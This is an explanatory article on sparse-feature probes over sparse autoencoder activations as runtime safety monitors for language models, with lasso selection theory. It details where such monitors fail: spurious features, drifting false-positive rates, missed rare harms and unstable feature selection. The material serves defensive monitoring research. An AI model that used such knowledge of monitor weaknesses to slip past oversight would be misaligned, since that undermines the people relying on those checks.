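# Can Probes Built on a Handful of Sparse Features Serve as Reliable Runtime Safety Monitors?

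## What is a safety monitor built on a few sparse features?

A runtime monitor is a classifier that scores a language model's inputs, outputs or internal state while people use the model, and that can trigger a block or a human review when the score is high. Developers add monitors because users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The most direct monitor is a second language model that checks the conversation. It can be accurate, but it adds expense and delay to every message. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a checker about as capable as the monitored model could double the expense.

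A monitor can use less compute by working from the numbers that the model produces internally as it generates an answer. Most such monitors use all of these numbers, but a sparse monitor uses only a handful of quantities derived from them, in the hope that a person can tell what each one responds to.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector of numbers called activations. Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model used in much of this research, has 42 layers and 3,584 activation coordinates per token at each layer. A single coordinate rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Information such as "this text is about weapons" tends to lie along a direction, which is a weighted combination of many coordinates.

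A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. The simplest is the linear probe:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $w$ holds one weight per coordinate, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high on harmful examples and low on harmless ones. The monitor raises an alarm when $p$ exceeds a threshold. A dense probe has a weight for every coordinate.

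Probes add little computation because the model has to compute $x$ anyway. They add only one multiplication per coordinate, or 3,584 per token for Gemma 2 9B, compared with roughly nine billion for the model itself. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) attached a much larger probe, with about 350,000 parameters, to a model from their company, Reflection AI. They measured a 0.6% drop in output throughput with 64 simultaneous users, though they gave the probe an extra GPU. A probe can also produce a score at every token, so a harmful answer can be stopped halfway through. Google DeepMind already runs dense probes in Gemini, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built another dense probe into Anthropic's jailbreak defences.

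The drawback of a dense probe is that when it flags a conversation, the only explanation is a list of 3,584 weights on coordinates that mean little individually.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations in a form that people may find easier to interpret. It has two halves. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, define them in essentially these terms:

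$$z = g(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction in activation space, and multiplying it by $x$ measures how far the activations point that way. The function $g$ then sets most of the results to zero, which gives $z$, a long vector with few non-zero entries. Each entry is a feature. The right-hand equation is the decoder, which approximates the activations as a sum of fixed directions, one per feature, each weighted by that feature's value. An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned.

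Training balances two aims, an accurate reconstruction and few active features:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of non-zero entries in } z)$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the vector sparser but the reconstruction worse. The SAE learns from ordinary text with no labels for harmfulness or anything else, which is why researchers hope its features match concepts the model itself uses.

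SAE designs differ mainly in $g$. In a JumpReLU SAE, the type used in Gemma Scope, a feature keeps its value if that value exceeds the feature's own threshold and is set to zero otherwise. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest values and zeroes the rest. A monitor can therefore compute a single JumpReLU feature on its own, but for a TopK feature it must also compute all the others to find which values are largest.

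In a typical case, the 3,584 coordinates of a Gemma 2 9B activation become 16,384 features. Only around 100 of these are active on any one token, so more than 99% of the feature vector is zeros. Gemma Scope also includes dictionaries of about a million features for the same model. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers the same range of widths for the newer Gemma 3 models, with a target of 10 to 150 active features per token.

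Features don't come with labels, so researchers usually collect passages that activate a feature and have a language model write a short description of what the passages share. Spanioli and David (2026), whose *GateWatch* system builds each monitor from about four features, caution that these descriptions are sometimes vague and occasionally wrong, and that some features have no clear interpretation.

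### How to build a sparse probe

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) proposed sparse probing to find which individual neurons of a language model track a given property. They limited a linear classifier to $k$ neurons and measured how its performance changed as they varied $k$. Researchers have since applied the same procedure to SAE features, usually with $k$ between 1 and about 100.

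Building such a monitor starts with labelled prompts. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, describes a harmful-prompt probe trained and tested on 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts, with near-duplicates grouped so that copies of one prompt could not appear in both the training and test sets. The harmless prompts need to be chosen as carefully as the harmful ones. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe for politicians, trained on politicians' names against random words, may detect people in general. Similarly, a probe trained on requests for bomb-making instructions against requests for recipes would detect any talk of explosives, including a chemistry teacher's questions.

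The language model processes each prompt, and the SAE encodes the activations at one chosen layer into a table with one row per token and one column for each of 16,384 features. A classifier needs one row per prompt, so pooling reduces the table to a single row. Last-token pooling keeps only the final row, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt. Maximum pooling keeps each feature's highest value in the prompt.

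Whether it is better to use each feature's maximum activation across the prompt or its activation at the last token seems to depend on the data. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, preliminary results from Anthropic on detecting prompts about bioweapons, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that the maximum did better on machine-written test prompts and the last token did better on human-written ones. They suspected that the maximum, which leaves about a hundred times as many active features per prompt, had let the classifier fit quirks of the synthetic text. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw little difference between the two methods when they probed for harmful intent, provided they used the token that closes the user's message as the last token. They guess that the model gathers the relevant information there.

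The next step is to choose $k$ features. There are about $4 \times 10^{35}$ ways to pick ten features from 16,384, so trying every combination is infeasible. Three shortcuts are common.

The plainest is the difference of class means. For each feature $i$, take its average value over the harmful prompts and its average over the harmless ones, and rank features by the gap:

$$d_i = \left|\, \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{harmless}} \,\right|$$

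Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) selected features this way in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 classification datasets. They set $k$ to 16 for probes that people could read and 128 for performance. Features can also be ranked by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a feature fired reduces uncertainty about the label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this ranking with $k$ set to 1, 20 and 100. Both rankings score features one at a time, so they can fill the list with near-copies of a single good feature and miss two features that are informative only in combination.

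The remaining shortcut considers all the features together. It fits a logistic classifier to the whole dictionary while charging a price for every weight:

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i|$$

Regression with an L1 penalty, known as the lasso, drives many weights to exactly zero. The features with non-zero weights form the support. Because the penalty also shrinks the remaining weights, Smith and colleagues refitted the classifier on the support without a penalty. They found that this method and the difference of means gave generally similar results. According to statistical theory, the lasso reliably picks the right features only under strict conditions.

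With the support $S$ settled, the classifier itself is small:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i z_i\Big)$$

A probe on ten features has eleven adjustable numbers, compared with 3,585 for the dense probe on Gemma 2 9B. Choosing the features using all the data before splitting it for cross-validation inflates the scores, because the held-out prompts have already influenced the choice. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by repeating the selection inside each training fold.

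The last step is to set the threshold, usually by running the finished probe on a separate set of harmless prompts and choosing a value so that no more than a fixed share of them, say 5%, score above it.

A running monitor needs only the encoder rows of its chosen features. Spanioli and David estimate that encoding all 16,384 features takes about 59 million multiplications per token, while encoding the 3.8 features their monitors use on average takes about 14,000. Sparse probes can therefore run with little compute, but a dense linear probe needs only 3,584 multiplications, so compute is no reason to prefer sparse probes.

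### Recall, false-positive rate and AUROC

Suppose a monitor scores ten prompts, five harmful and five harmless:

| Prompts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.95, 0.90, 0.75, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Harmless | 0.80, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor flags four of the five harmful prompts, a recall of 80%. It also flags one of the five harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 eliminates false positives but lowers recall to 40%. To catch the last harmful prompt, the threshold must be below 0.30, where the monitor also flags two harmless prompts.

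AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a monitor's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The ten prompts make 25 such pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84. Random guessing would give 0.5, and ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one would give 1.0.

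Researchers like AUROC because it does not depend on a choice of threshold, but this is also its weakness as a measure of a deployed monitor. A second monitor could rank four harmful prompts above all the harmless ones and the fifth above just one of them. It would also rank the harmful prompt higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, giving it the same AUROC of 0.84. But it would catch 80% of the harmful prompts with no false positives, twice as many as the original monitor.

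The false-positive rate matters even more when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful, and the monitor in the table uses the 0.5 threshold. Out of 10,000 conversations, it would catch eight of the ten harmful ones and raise about 2,000 false alarms. Alfano and colleagues treat high recall at a low false-positive rate as the central requirement because a service that blocks too many legitimate conversations becomes unusable.

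### The case for using few features

The first argument for sparse probes is that they are less prone to overfitting. A classifier with thousands of weights can memorise chance patterns in its training set, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that one with very few weights lacks the capacity to do so.

This is true of fitting the probe but less obviously true of selecting its features. If all 16,384 features were pure noise, each firing on any given prompt with probability one half, about four would match the labels on twelve prompts by chance, and a one-feature probe built on any of them would look perfect. The danger is smaller in practice because real training sets are much larger (Smith and colleagues had about 4,000 examples) and real features are mostly inactive. Still, choosing features from a large dictionary also requires evidence, which the number of weights in the final classifier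 doesn't reflect.

The next argument is that people can inspect the monitor. Bricken and colleagues give the attractive example of a small decision tree for bioweapons prompts that depends on three features. One fires on mentions of dangerous pathogens, another on how to make something airborne, and the third on how to keep a pathogen viable. A reviewer can see at once what such a monitor relies on and object if one of the features looks wrong, which nobody can do with a dense probe's weights.

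The most ambitious claim is that sparse probes should carry over to unfamiliar inputs. Smith and colleagues explain why they once expected this. They thought harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger or violence, and that a good SAE would give each concept its own feature or small group of features. A sparse probe would use only those features, whereas a dense probe could also pick up many weak cues that happen to accompany harm in the training data. Bricken and colleagues found some early support for this, since their feature-based classifier held up better than one trained on raw activations when they converted test prompts into other languages and encodings. But their main classifiers were not limited to a handful of features, so the result is stronger evidence for using SAE features than for using only a few of them.

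### The case against

The main objection is that an SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features cannot contain information about the input that the activations lack, and they usually contain less.

A little algebra shows how tight the constraint is. When a JumpReLU feature is active, its value is just $w_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $w_i$ is its encoder row. If all the chosen features are active, the sparse probe's score before the logistic function is

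$$b + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i (w_i \cdot x + b_i) = \Big(\sum_{i \in S} \beta_i w_i\Big) \cdot x + \text{constant}$$

and this is a linear probe on the raw activations. The only difference is that its weight vector has to be a mixture of $k$ encoder rows that someone trained for another purpose, while a dense probe may use any direction at all. The sparse probe does have two things that a plain linear probe lacks. Its features switch off completely below their thresholds, and maximum pooling lets it combine evidence from different parts of a prompt. Whether these make up for the lost freedom is an empirical question, and the dense probe starts ahead.

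There is direct evidence that the SAE discards useful information. Smith and colleagues trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the original activations. The probes lost only about 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Where Bricken and colleagues' feature classifiers trailed, adding back the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct, closed the gap. The residual alone did about as well as the features, which suggests that it isn't just noise.

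Smith and colleagues also came to doubt the argument about unfamiliar inputs. They distinguish noise, meaning accidents of one training sample, from spurious correlations, which hold throughout the training distribution but fail outside it. Enough data solves the problem of noise with or without sparsity. Spurious correlations are harder to deal with because an SAE may well have a clean feature for them too. In an early version of their own data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, and a feature that apparently tracked question marks was among the best at separating the two classes. Any selection rule based on predictive power would have kept that feature. A person looking at the list rejected it, so better transfer depends partly on someone reading the features.

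They also raise the possibility that harmful intent is not a simple function of a few concepts. It may depend on fine judgements by whoever wrote the labels, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not contain a short list of features that identifies it. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that, in their own tests, features that matched the model's true concepts exactly might still give a probe only a mild advantage.

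### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call a sparse monitor reliable may have any of three properties in mind, and a monitor can have one without the others.

Feature selection is repeatable if the procedure returns the same features when a team draws a fresh sample of prompts or retrains the SAE from a different random seed. This matters to anyone who wants to use the chosen features to explain how the model represents harm. A retrained SAE may not even contain the same features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained many SAEs on the same activations and found that some features recur in nearly every run and others in almost none.

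Another is that the monitor detects harm on inputs unlike its training data (distribution shift), such as new jailbreaks, other languages and much longer conversations. A monitor can do this even if the selected features change from run to run. If two features both fire on talk of weapons, the procedure may pick either one and the monitor will work equally well. Repeatable selection doesn't ensure good detection either. The procedure would have kept picking the question-mark feature in fresh samples of the same flawed data, even though that feature has nothing to do with harm.

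Finally, a reliable monitor keeps false alarms at a tolerable level, using a threshold fixed in advance. A high AUROC does not guarantee this. Suppose a new kind of traffic raises every score in the ten-prompt example a little without changing the order, so that the harmless prompt at 0.40 now scores 0.55. The AUROC is still 0.84, but at the old threshold of 0.5 the false-positive rate has doubled to 40%. The tolerable level also varies widely. Alfano and colleagues calibrated their probe to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless conversations, while the system Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic. Over 10,000 ordinary conversations, a rate of 5% would mean 500 interruptions and 0.05% would mean five.

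## When does the lasso find the right features?

Statisticians judge the lasso against an ideal case in which the label is a weighted sum of a few features plus random noise, and the true weight of every other feature is exactly zero. The features with non-zero true weights are the relevant ones, and the lasso succeeds if it gives non-zero weights to exactly those features. Harm may well not have this structure. But researchers have precise results for the ideal case, and a method that picks the wrong features there is unlikely to pick the right ones from a sparse autoencoder.

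### The lasso objective

Most of the theory concerns squared loss, which treats the label as a number, say +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Take $n$ prompts and $p$ features, and rescale each feature to have mean zero and variance one. The lasso chooses the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - \sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j|$$

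where $z_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ on prompt $i$. The first term measures prediction error, and the second charges $\lambda$ for each unit of weight.

Write $r_i$ for the residual, the part of label $i$ that the fitted model leaves unexplained. The covariance of feature $j$ with the residual is

$$g_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{ij}\,r_i$$

Moving a weight away from zero by a tiny amount $\delta$ lowers the first term by $|g_j|\,\delta$ at best and raises the second by $\lambda\delta$, so the move pays only if $|g_j|$ exceeds $\lambda$. For a feature already in the model, the gain and the cost must balance, because otherwise a small change in its weight would improve the objective. At the minimum, therefore,

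$$g_j = \lambda\,\text{sign}(\hat\beta_j)\ \text{ if } \hat\beta_j \neq 0, \qquad |g_j| \le \lambda\ \text{ if } \hat\beta_j = 0$$

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the lasso. When $\lambda$ is very large, every weight is zero. As $\lambda$ falls, features enter one at a time, producing a sequence of models called the lasso path. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes closely related procedures that build a model by repeatedly picking the feature most correlated with the current residual.

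The first KKT condition implies that every selected feature still has a covariance of $\lambda$ with the residual. The model therefore always fails to explain some of the signal that these features could explain, because their weights are too small (an effect known as shrinkage). An irrelevant feature that correlates with this leftover signal can then enter the model.

### An example with three features

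Suppose harmfulness is the sum of two uncorrelated features, one that fires on weapons and one that fires on requests for step-by-step instructions. Each has a true weight of 1. A third feature fires on military manuals. It has a correlation of $c$ with each of the other two but doesn't help predict harmfulness once those two are known. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume there is no noise.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and the lasso has found the right two features. Because these features are uncorrelated, shrinkage lowers each weight by exactly $\lambda$, from 1 to 0.9. The residual is then $0.1 z_1 + 0.1 z_2$, and its covariance with the third feature is $0.1c + 0.1c = 0.2c$. The lasso leaves out the third feature only if $0.2c$ is at most $\lambda = 0.1$.

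| True weights | $c$ | Third feature's covariance with the residual | Outcome at $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.4 | 0.08 | Stays out |
| 1 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.12 | Enters |
| 1 and −1 | 0.6 | 0 | Stays out |

In the last row, the second feature is evidence against harm, as a feature for fiction might be, so the two leftovers cancel in the third feature for any value of $c$.

Changing the penalty $\lambda$ would not help in the middle row. The leftover signal and the limit are both proportional to $\lambda$, so the requirement is always $2c < 1$. With $c = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the lasso gives the three features weights of about 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07. The third weight is not zero because a little weight there makes up for shrinkage in both of the others, and the total penalty is smaller.

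The third feature is also the first to enter, because its covariance with the label is $2c = 1.2$, compared with 1 for each relevant feature. Scoring features one at a time, such as by the difference of class means, would tend to rank it first for the same reason.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, simulated nearly the same situation with 1,000 examples, noise, and a correlation of two thirds. When the true weights were 2 and 3, the lasso selected the irrelevant feature first and never dropped it. When the weights were −2 and 3, the lasso selected the right two features at a suitable penalty.

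### The irrepresentable condition and the minimum-weight condition

The same argument works for any number of features. Let $S$ be the set of $s$ relevant features, $C_{SS}$ the matrix of correlations among them, and $C_{jS}$ the row of correlations between an irrelevant feature $j$ and each of them. If the lasso selects exactly $S$ with the right signs, and there is no noise, the KKT conditions give

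$$\hat\beta_S = \beta_S - \lambda\, C_{SS}^{-1}\,\text{sign}(\beta_S) \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_j = \lambda\, C_{jS}\,C_{SS}^{-1}\,\text{sign}(\beta_S)$$

The irrelevant feature stays out if $|g_j|$ is below $\lambda$. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives Zhao and Yu's irrepresentable condition:

$$\big|\,C_{jS}\,C_{SS}^{-1}\,\text{sign}(\beta_S)\,\big| < 1 \quad\text{for every irrelevant feature } j$$

The product $C_{jS}\,C_{SS}^{-1}$ contains the weights for predicting feature $j$ from the relevant features. The condition therefore limits how well the relevant features can predict an irrelevant one, after terms of opposite sign cancel. Zhao and Yu proved that this condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to recover the right features and signs. If it holds with some margin, the probability of recovering them approaches 1 as the data grow, given suitable penalties and some technical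 assumptions. Meinshausen and Yu (2009) note in *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* that no sequence of penalties achieves this if the condition fails, so more data does not solve the problem.

The condition is harder to meet when more features are relevant. With only one relevant feature, it holds for any correlation below 1. Javanmard and Montanari (2013), in *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition*, extend the three-feature example to $s$ uncorrelated relevant features with positive weights. An irrelevant feature enters once its correlation with each of them exceeds $1/s$, which is 0.05 for twenty relevant features. Zhao and Yu show that the condition holds for every pattern of signs if all correlations between features are below $1/(2s-1)$, or about 0.026 for twenty relevant features.

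Correlations above these limits don't always cause failure, since they may cancel out. To see how often the condition holds in less favourable cases, Zhao and Yu generated random correlation matrices. All of them met it when one of 8 features was relevant, but only 19.5% did when 32 of 256 were relevant. When 64 of 256 were relevant, none of the 1,000 matrices met it.

The irrepresentable condition keeps irrelevant features out, but a minimum-weight condition is also needed to keep the lasso from missing relevant ones (Gauraha and Parui, 2016, *Constraints and Conditions*). In the first equation above, shrinkage sets small weights to zero. For uncorrelated features, that means any true weight below $\lambda$. The minimum-weight condition, often called the beta-min condition, requires every relevant weight to be larger than this threshold.

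We can't make $\lambda$ tiny because of noise. Even an irrelevant feature typically has a chance covariance with the noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise's standard deviation. The largest of $p$ such covariances is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log p/n}$, using natural logarithms. For 16,384 features and 4,000 prompts, this is about $0.07\sigma$. A penalty high enough to exclude the irrelevant features will also exclude relevant features with weights below roughly that level.

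### How many examples does the lasso need?

Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, worked out how much data exact recovery takes when the features are independent and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The threshold is

$$n \approx 2s\log(p-s) + s + 1$$

With more examples than this, the probability of finding exactly the right support approaches 1 as the problem grows, provided the relevant weights are large enough and the penalty is suitable. With fewer, it approaches zero for any penalty. In his simulations with up to 512 features, the success rate rose steeply around the predicted point. (The paper's abstract leaves out the factor $s$ in the first term, but the theorem includes it.)

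For a dictionary of 16,384 features with 20 relevant, the formula gives

$$2 \times 20 \times \log(16{,}364) + 21 \approx 388 + 21 \approx 410 \text{ examples}$$

The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the dictionary's size, so a dictionary of about a million features raises it to only about 575. Smith and colleagues' roughly 4,000 examples would be enough for almost 200 relevant features in a dictionary of 16,384. If independence held, a shortage of data would rarely be the obstacle to building a sparse monitor.

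The guarantee needs many more examples when features are correlated. Correlation multiplies the first term of Wainwright's sufficient sample size by at least $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the margin by which the irrepresentable condition holds for every combination of signs. In the three-feature example with $c = 0.4$, the margin is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, so the factor is at least 25. With the same margin, the guarantee for 20 relevant features in 16,384 would need at least about 9,700 examples. Fewer might suffice in practice, because Wainwright's sample size is an upper bound on the number required.

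The lasso selects irrelevant features even when all features are independent, if many of them are relevant. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) simulated 1,000 independent features, of which 200 had large weights, with 1,010 examples and little noise. Ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, almost always ranked all 200 relevant features above the irrelevant ones. But over 100 simulated datasets, the lasso selected an average of only 32 relevant features before its first irrelevant one. By the time it had selected all 200, irrelevant features made up 15% of its selection on average.

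The cause is again shrinkage, which leaves part of the signal from each of the 200 relevant features in the residual. Together these leftovers act like noise, and some irrelevant features correlate with it by chance. Su and colleagues proved that when the relevant features are a fixed fraction of the total, no point on the lasso path has both few false discoveries and few misses. Stronger signals don't prevent this, even if the label has no noise.

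This is consistent with Wainwright's result. His formula requires about 2,900 examples for that simulation, nearly three times as many as it used. Which result applies to harm depends on how many features are involved. If harm depends on twenty features, a few thousand examples are well above his threshold, at least when the features are independent. If it depends weakly on many hundreds, as it might if the labels reflect subtle judgements, the lasso will start selecting wrong features early on the path, and a monitor limited to its first 20 or 100 features will include some of them.

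### What changes with logistic regression?

All these results are for squared loss, but monitors usually use logistic regression. The KKT conditions keep the same form, except that the residual is now the label (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability, so irrelevant features can enter for the same reason.

The best-known guarantee for the logistic version comes from Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*. They studied networks of variables that each take the value −1 or +1, such as the votes of politicians on a bill. They used L1-penalised logistic regression to predict each variable from all the others and so find which ones are directly linked to it. Their method recovers the right links with high probability if a version of the irrepresentable condition holds, the weights of the true links are above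 a minimum size, and there is enough data.

Their condition replaces the ordinary correlation matrix with one that weights each example by $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the predicted probability. The weight is 0.25 at $q = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $q = 0.99$, so correlations between features on borderline prompts matter most. Two features might seem unrelated over a whole dataset and still be strongly correlated among the ambiguous requests that are hardest to classify.

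The theorem shows that $L\,d^3\log p$ examples are enough, where $d$ is the largest number of direct links for any variable and $L$ is an unspecified constant. With $d = 20$ and $p = 16{,}384$, the formula gives about 78,000 examples times $L$. A logistic monitor may need fewer, but the guarantee for 410 examples doesn't carry over to logistic regression. The theorem also assumes two-valued variables with a particular joint distribution, which SAE features don't have.

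### Do SAE features meet the assumptions?

An SAE's features are probably far from independent, because the concepts they track overlap. Weapons, injuries and crime come up in the same conversations. Some concepts are also nested inside others. A larger dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, which researchers call feature splitting.

Nesting can break the irrepresentable condition even when features fire at ordinary frequencies. Suppose a broad weapons feature fires on 10% of prompts. A firearms feature and an explosives feature each fire on 4%, never together and always alongside the weapons feature. The weapons feature fires without them on the remaining 2%, which concern things like kitchen knives. If only prompts about firearms or explosives are harmful, the weapons feature is irrelevant once the other two are in the model. For simple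 on-off features, its correlation with each of them is 0.61, and the left-hand side of the irrepresentable condition comes to 1.28. The lasso therefore adds the weapons feature, which slightly raises the monitor's score on the kitchen-knife prompts.

A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire on cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a weapons feature might fire on every weapon except firearms, because a firearms feature fires on those prompts instead. If the lasso selects only the weapons feature, the monitor would miss firearms, and no one could tell this from the feature's label.

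Whether the lasso would select the specific feature depends on how often it fires. Gaussian features vary on every prompt, so each prompt provides some evidence about all of them. SAE features are zero most of the time. Consider a feature that fires equally strongly on $m$ of $n$ prompts, all of them harmful, in a dataset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Its covariance with the label is about $\sqrt{m/n}$. Before any other feature has entered, a penalty that excludes chance correlations is about $\sqrt{2\log p/n}$. The feature can enter only if

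$$m > 2\log p \approx 19 \quad\text{for } p = 16{,}384$$

So even a feature that has never fired on a harmless prompt has to fire on about 20 harmful ones before the lasso selects it. Fewer may be enough once other features have explained most of the label. Still, meeting the minimum-weight condition requires enough examples of every kind of harm that has its own feature, and rare kinds are the most likely to have too few. A team can lower the penalty so that the lasso selects features for rare harms, but it will then also select features that fired on harmful prompts by chance.

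The main difficulty is that nobody knows which features are the right ones, or whether a right set exists. The theorems compare the lasso's choice with a true support, but a harm monitor's labels come from people's judgements, and its dictionary comes from a network trained without those labels. If one broad feature fires wherever any of three narrow ones does, a probe may reach the same scores with either the broad feature or all three narrow ones. Su and colleagues studied independent features because, when many features are correlated, it isn't clear which selections should count as false. Meinshausen and Yu point out that if two equally sparse sets of weights give identical predictions on the data, no method can identify the true one.

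A team also cannot easily check the irrepresentable condition, because it depends on the unknown support. If the features that the lasso selected pass the test, that is no evidence that the selection is correct. Javanmard and Montanari show that, without noise, the lasso's own support always satisfies a slightly weaker version of the condition, in which the left-hand side may equal 1. In the three-feature example, the set of all three features passes because no feature is left outside it.

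### Why good prediction needs less

The lasso can predict well with the wrong features. In the three-feature example with $c = 0.6$, the irrelevant feature alone explains 72% of the variation in the label, while either relevant feature alone explains only 50%. If the aim is to detect harm in traffic that resembles the training data, the irrelevant feature is the best choice for a monitor limited to one feature.

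A short argument shows how little prediction requires. Gauraha and Parui start from the fact that the lasso's weights $\hat\beta$ cannot score worse on the lasso objective than the true weights $\beta$ do. If $\lambda$ is at least as large as every feature's covariance with the noise, a few lines of algebra lead from there to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{p}(\hat\beta_j - \beta_j)\,z_{ij}\Big)^2 \le 4\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j|$$

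The left-hand side is the average squared gap between the lasso's predictions and the ideal ones. With more data, the inequality holds for a smaller $\lambda$, so the gap shrinks towards zero. The argument works however correlated the features are, even if two of them are identical.

Sharper bounds on the prediction error do need a condition on the correlations, but a weaker one than selection needs. The compatibility condition roughly requires that any change concentrated on the relevant weights alters the predictions. Gauraha and Parui illustrate the difference with four uncorrelated relevant features and an irrelevant fifth that is equally correlated with each. The irrepresentable condition requires that correlation to be below 1/4, while the compatibility condition holds for any value below 1/2, the largest mathematically possible in this set-up.

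Meinshausen and Yu proved a guarantee stronger than accurate prediction but weaker than exact selection. Under conditions weaker than the irrepresentable condition, the lasso's weights still approach the true ones as the data grow. With high probability, the support then includes all the important features plus a limited number of extras with very small weights, such as the 0.07 on the military-manuals feature. This supports using the lasso to narrow thousands of candidates to a shortlist. It is less helpful for a monitor that keeps only the first $k$ features to enter, because the guarantee covers the whole support at a suitably small penalty, and an irrelevant feature may enter before the relevant ones.

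The prediction results also assume that new prompts resemble the old ones. Hesterberg and colleagues describe a study of diabetes patients in which two blood measurements had a correlation of 0.90. Late on the lasso path, the weights on these measurements grew quickly in opposite directions, and the two terms largely cancelled. This did little harm to predictions for the patients in the study, but Hesterberg and colleagues warn that predictions could become unstable for new patients whose measurements were related differently.

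### Why tuning for prediction selects too many features

Teams usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, taking the value that predicts best on held-out data. That value is normally too small to select only the relevant features, because a penalty large enough to keep irrelevant features out also shrinks the relevant weights, which harms prediction. A smaller penalty lets in some irrelevant features, but their weights are so small that they barely affect predictions.

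In an idealised case, 16,384 features are exactly uncorrelated, and 20 of them are relevant and have large weights. If everything is measured in units of the noise in a single estimated weight, a penalty of $t$ lowers each relevant weight by $t$, which adds $20t^2$ to the squared error. The lasso selects an irrelevant feature if its noise exceeds $t$, and that feature adds only the square of the excess. The total error is lowest at $t \approx 2.6$, where the lasso selects about 160 irrelevant features alongside the 20 relevant ones. Raising $t$ to 4 excludes all but about one irrelevant feature but nearly doubles the error.

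Kumar, Bhattacharyya and Bouchard (2021), in *Numerical Characterization of Support Recovery in Sparse Regression with Correlated Design*, saw the same tendency in over 28 million fits to simulated data with 500 features. They combined the lasso and four other sparse methods with five rules for setting the penalty. Cross-validation and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes a model by a fixed 2 per feature, produced more false positives than the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes it by $\log n$ per feature, or about 8 with 4,000 examples. BIC did better when few features were relevant, and the more lenient rules did better when many were.

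The penalty setting that gives a monitor its best cross-validated score is therefore likely to differ from the one that gives the most trustworthy list of features. Smith and colleagues refitted the weights without a penalty, which undoes the shrinkage of the chosen features' weights but doesn't change which features were chosen. Modified versions of the lasso can reduce the conflict by penalising large weights less.

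### Sparsity and stability

A learning method is uniformly stable if removing any one training example has only a small effect on its loss for any possible new input. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) proved in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* that sparse methods, including the lasso, cannot be uniformly stable. Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, is uniformly stable, but it doesn't set weights to zero.

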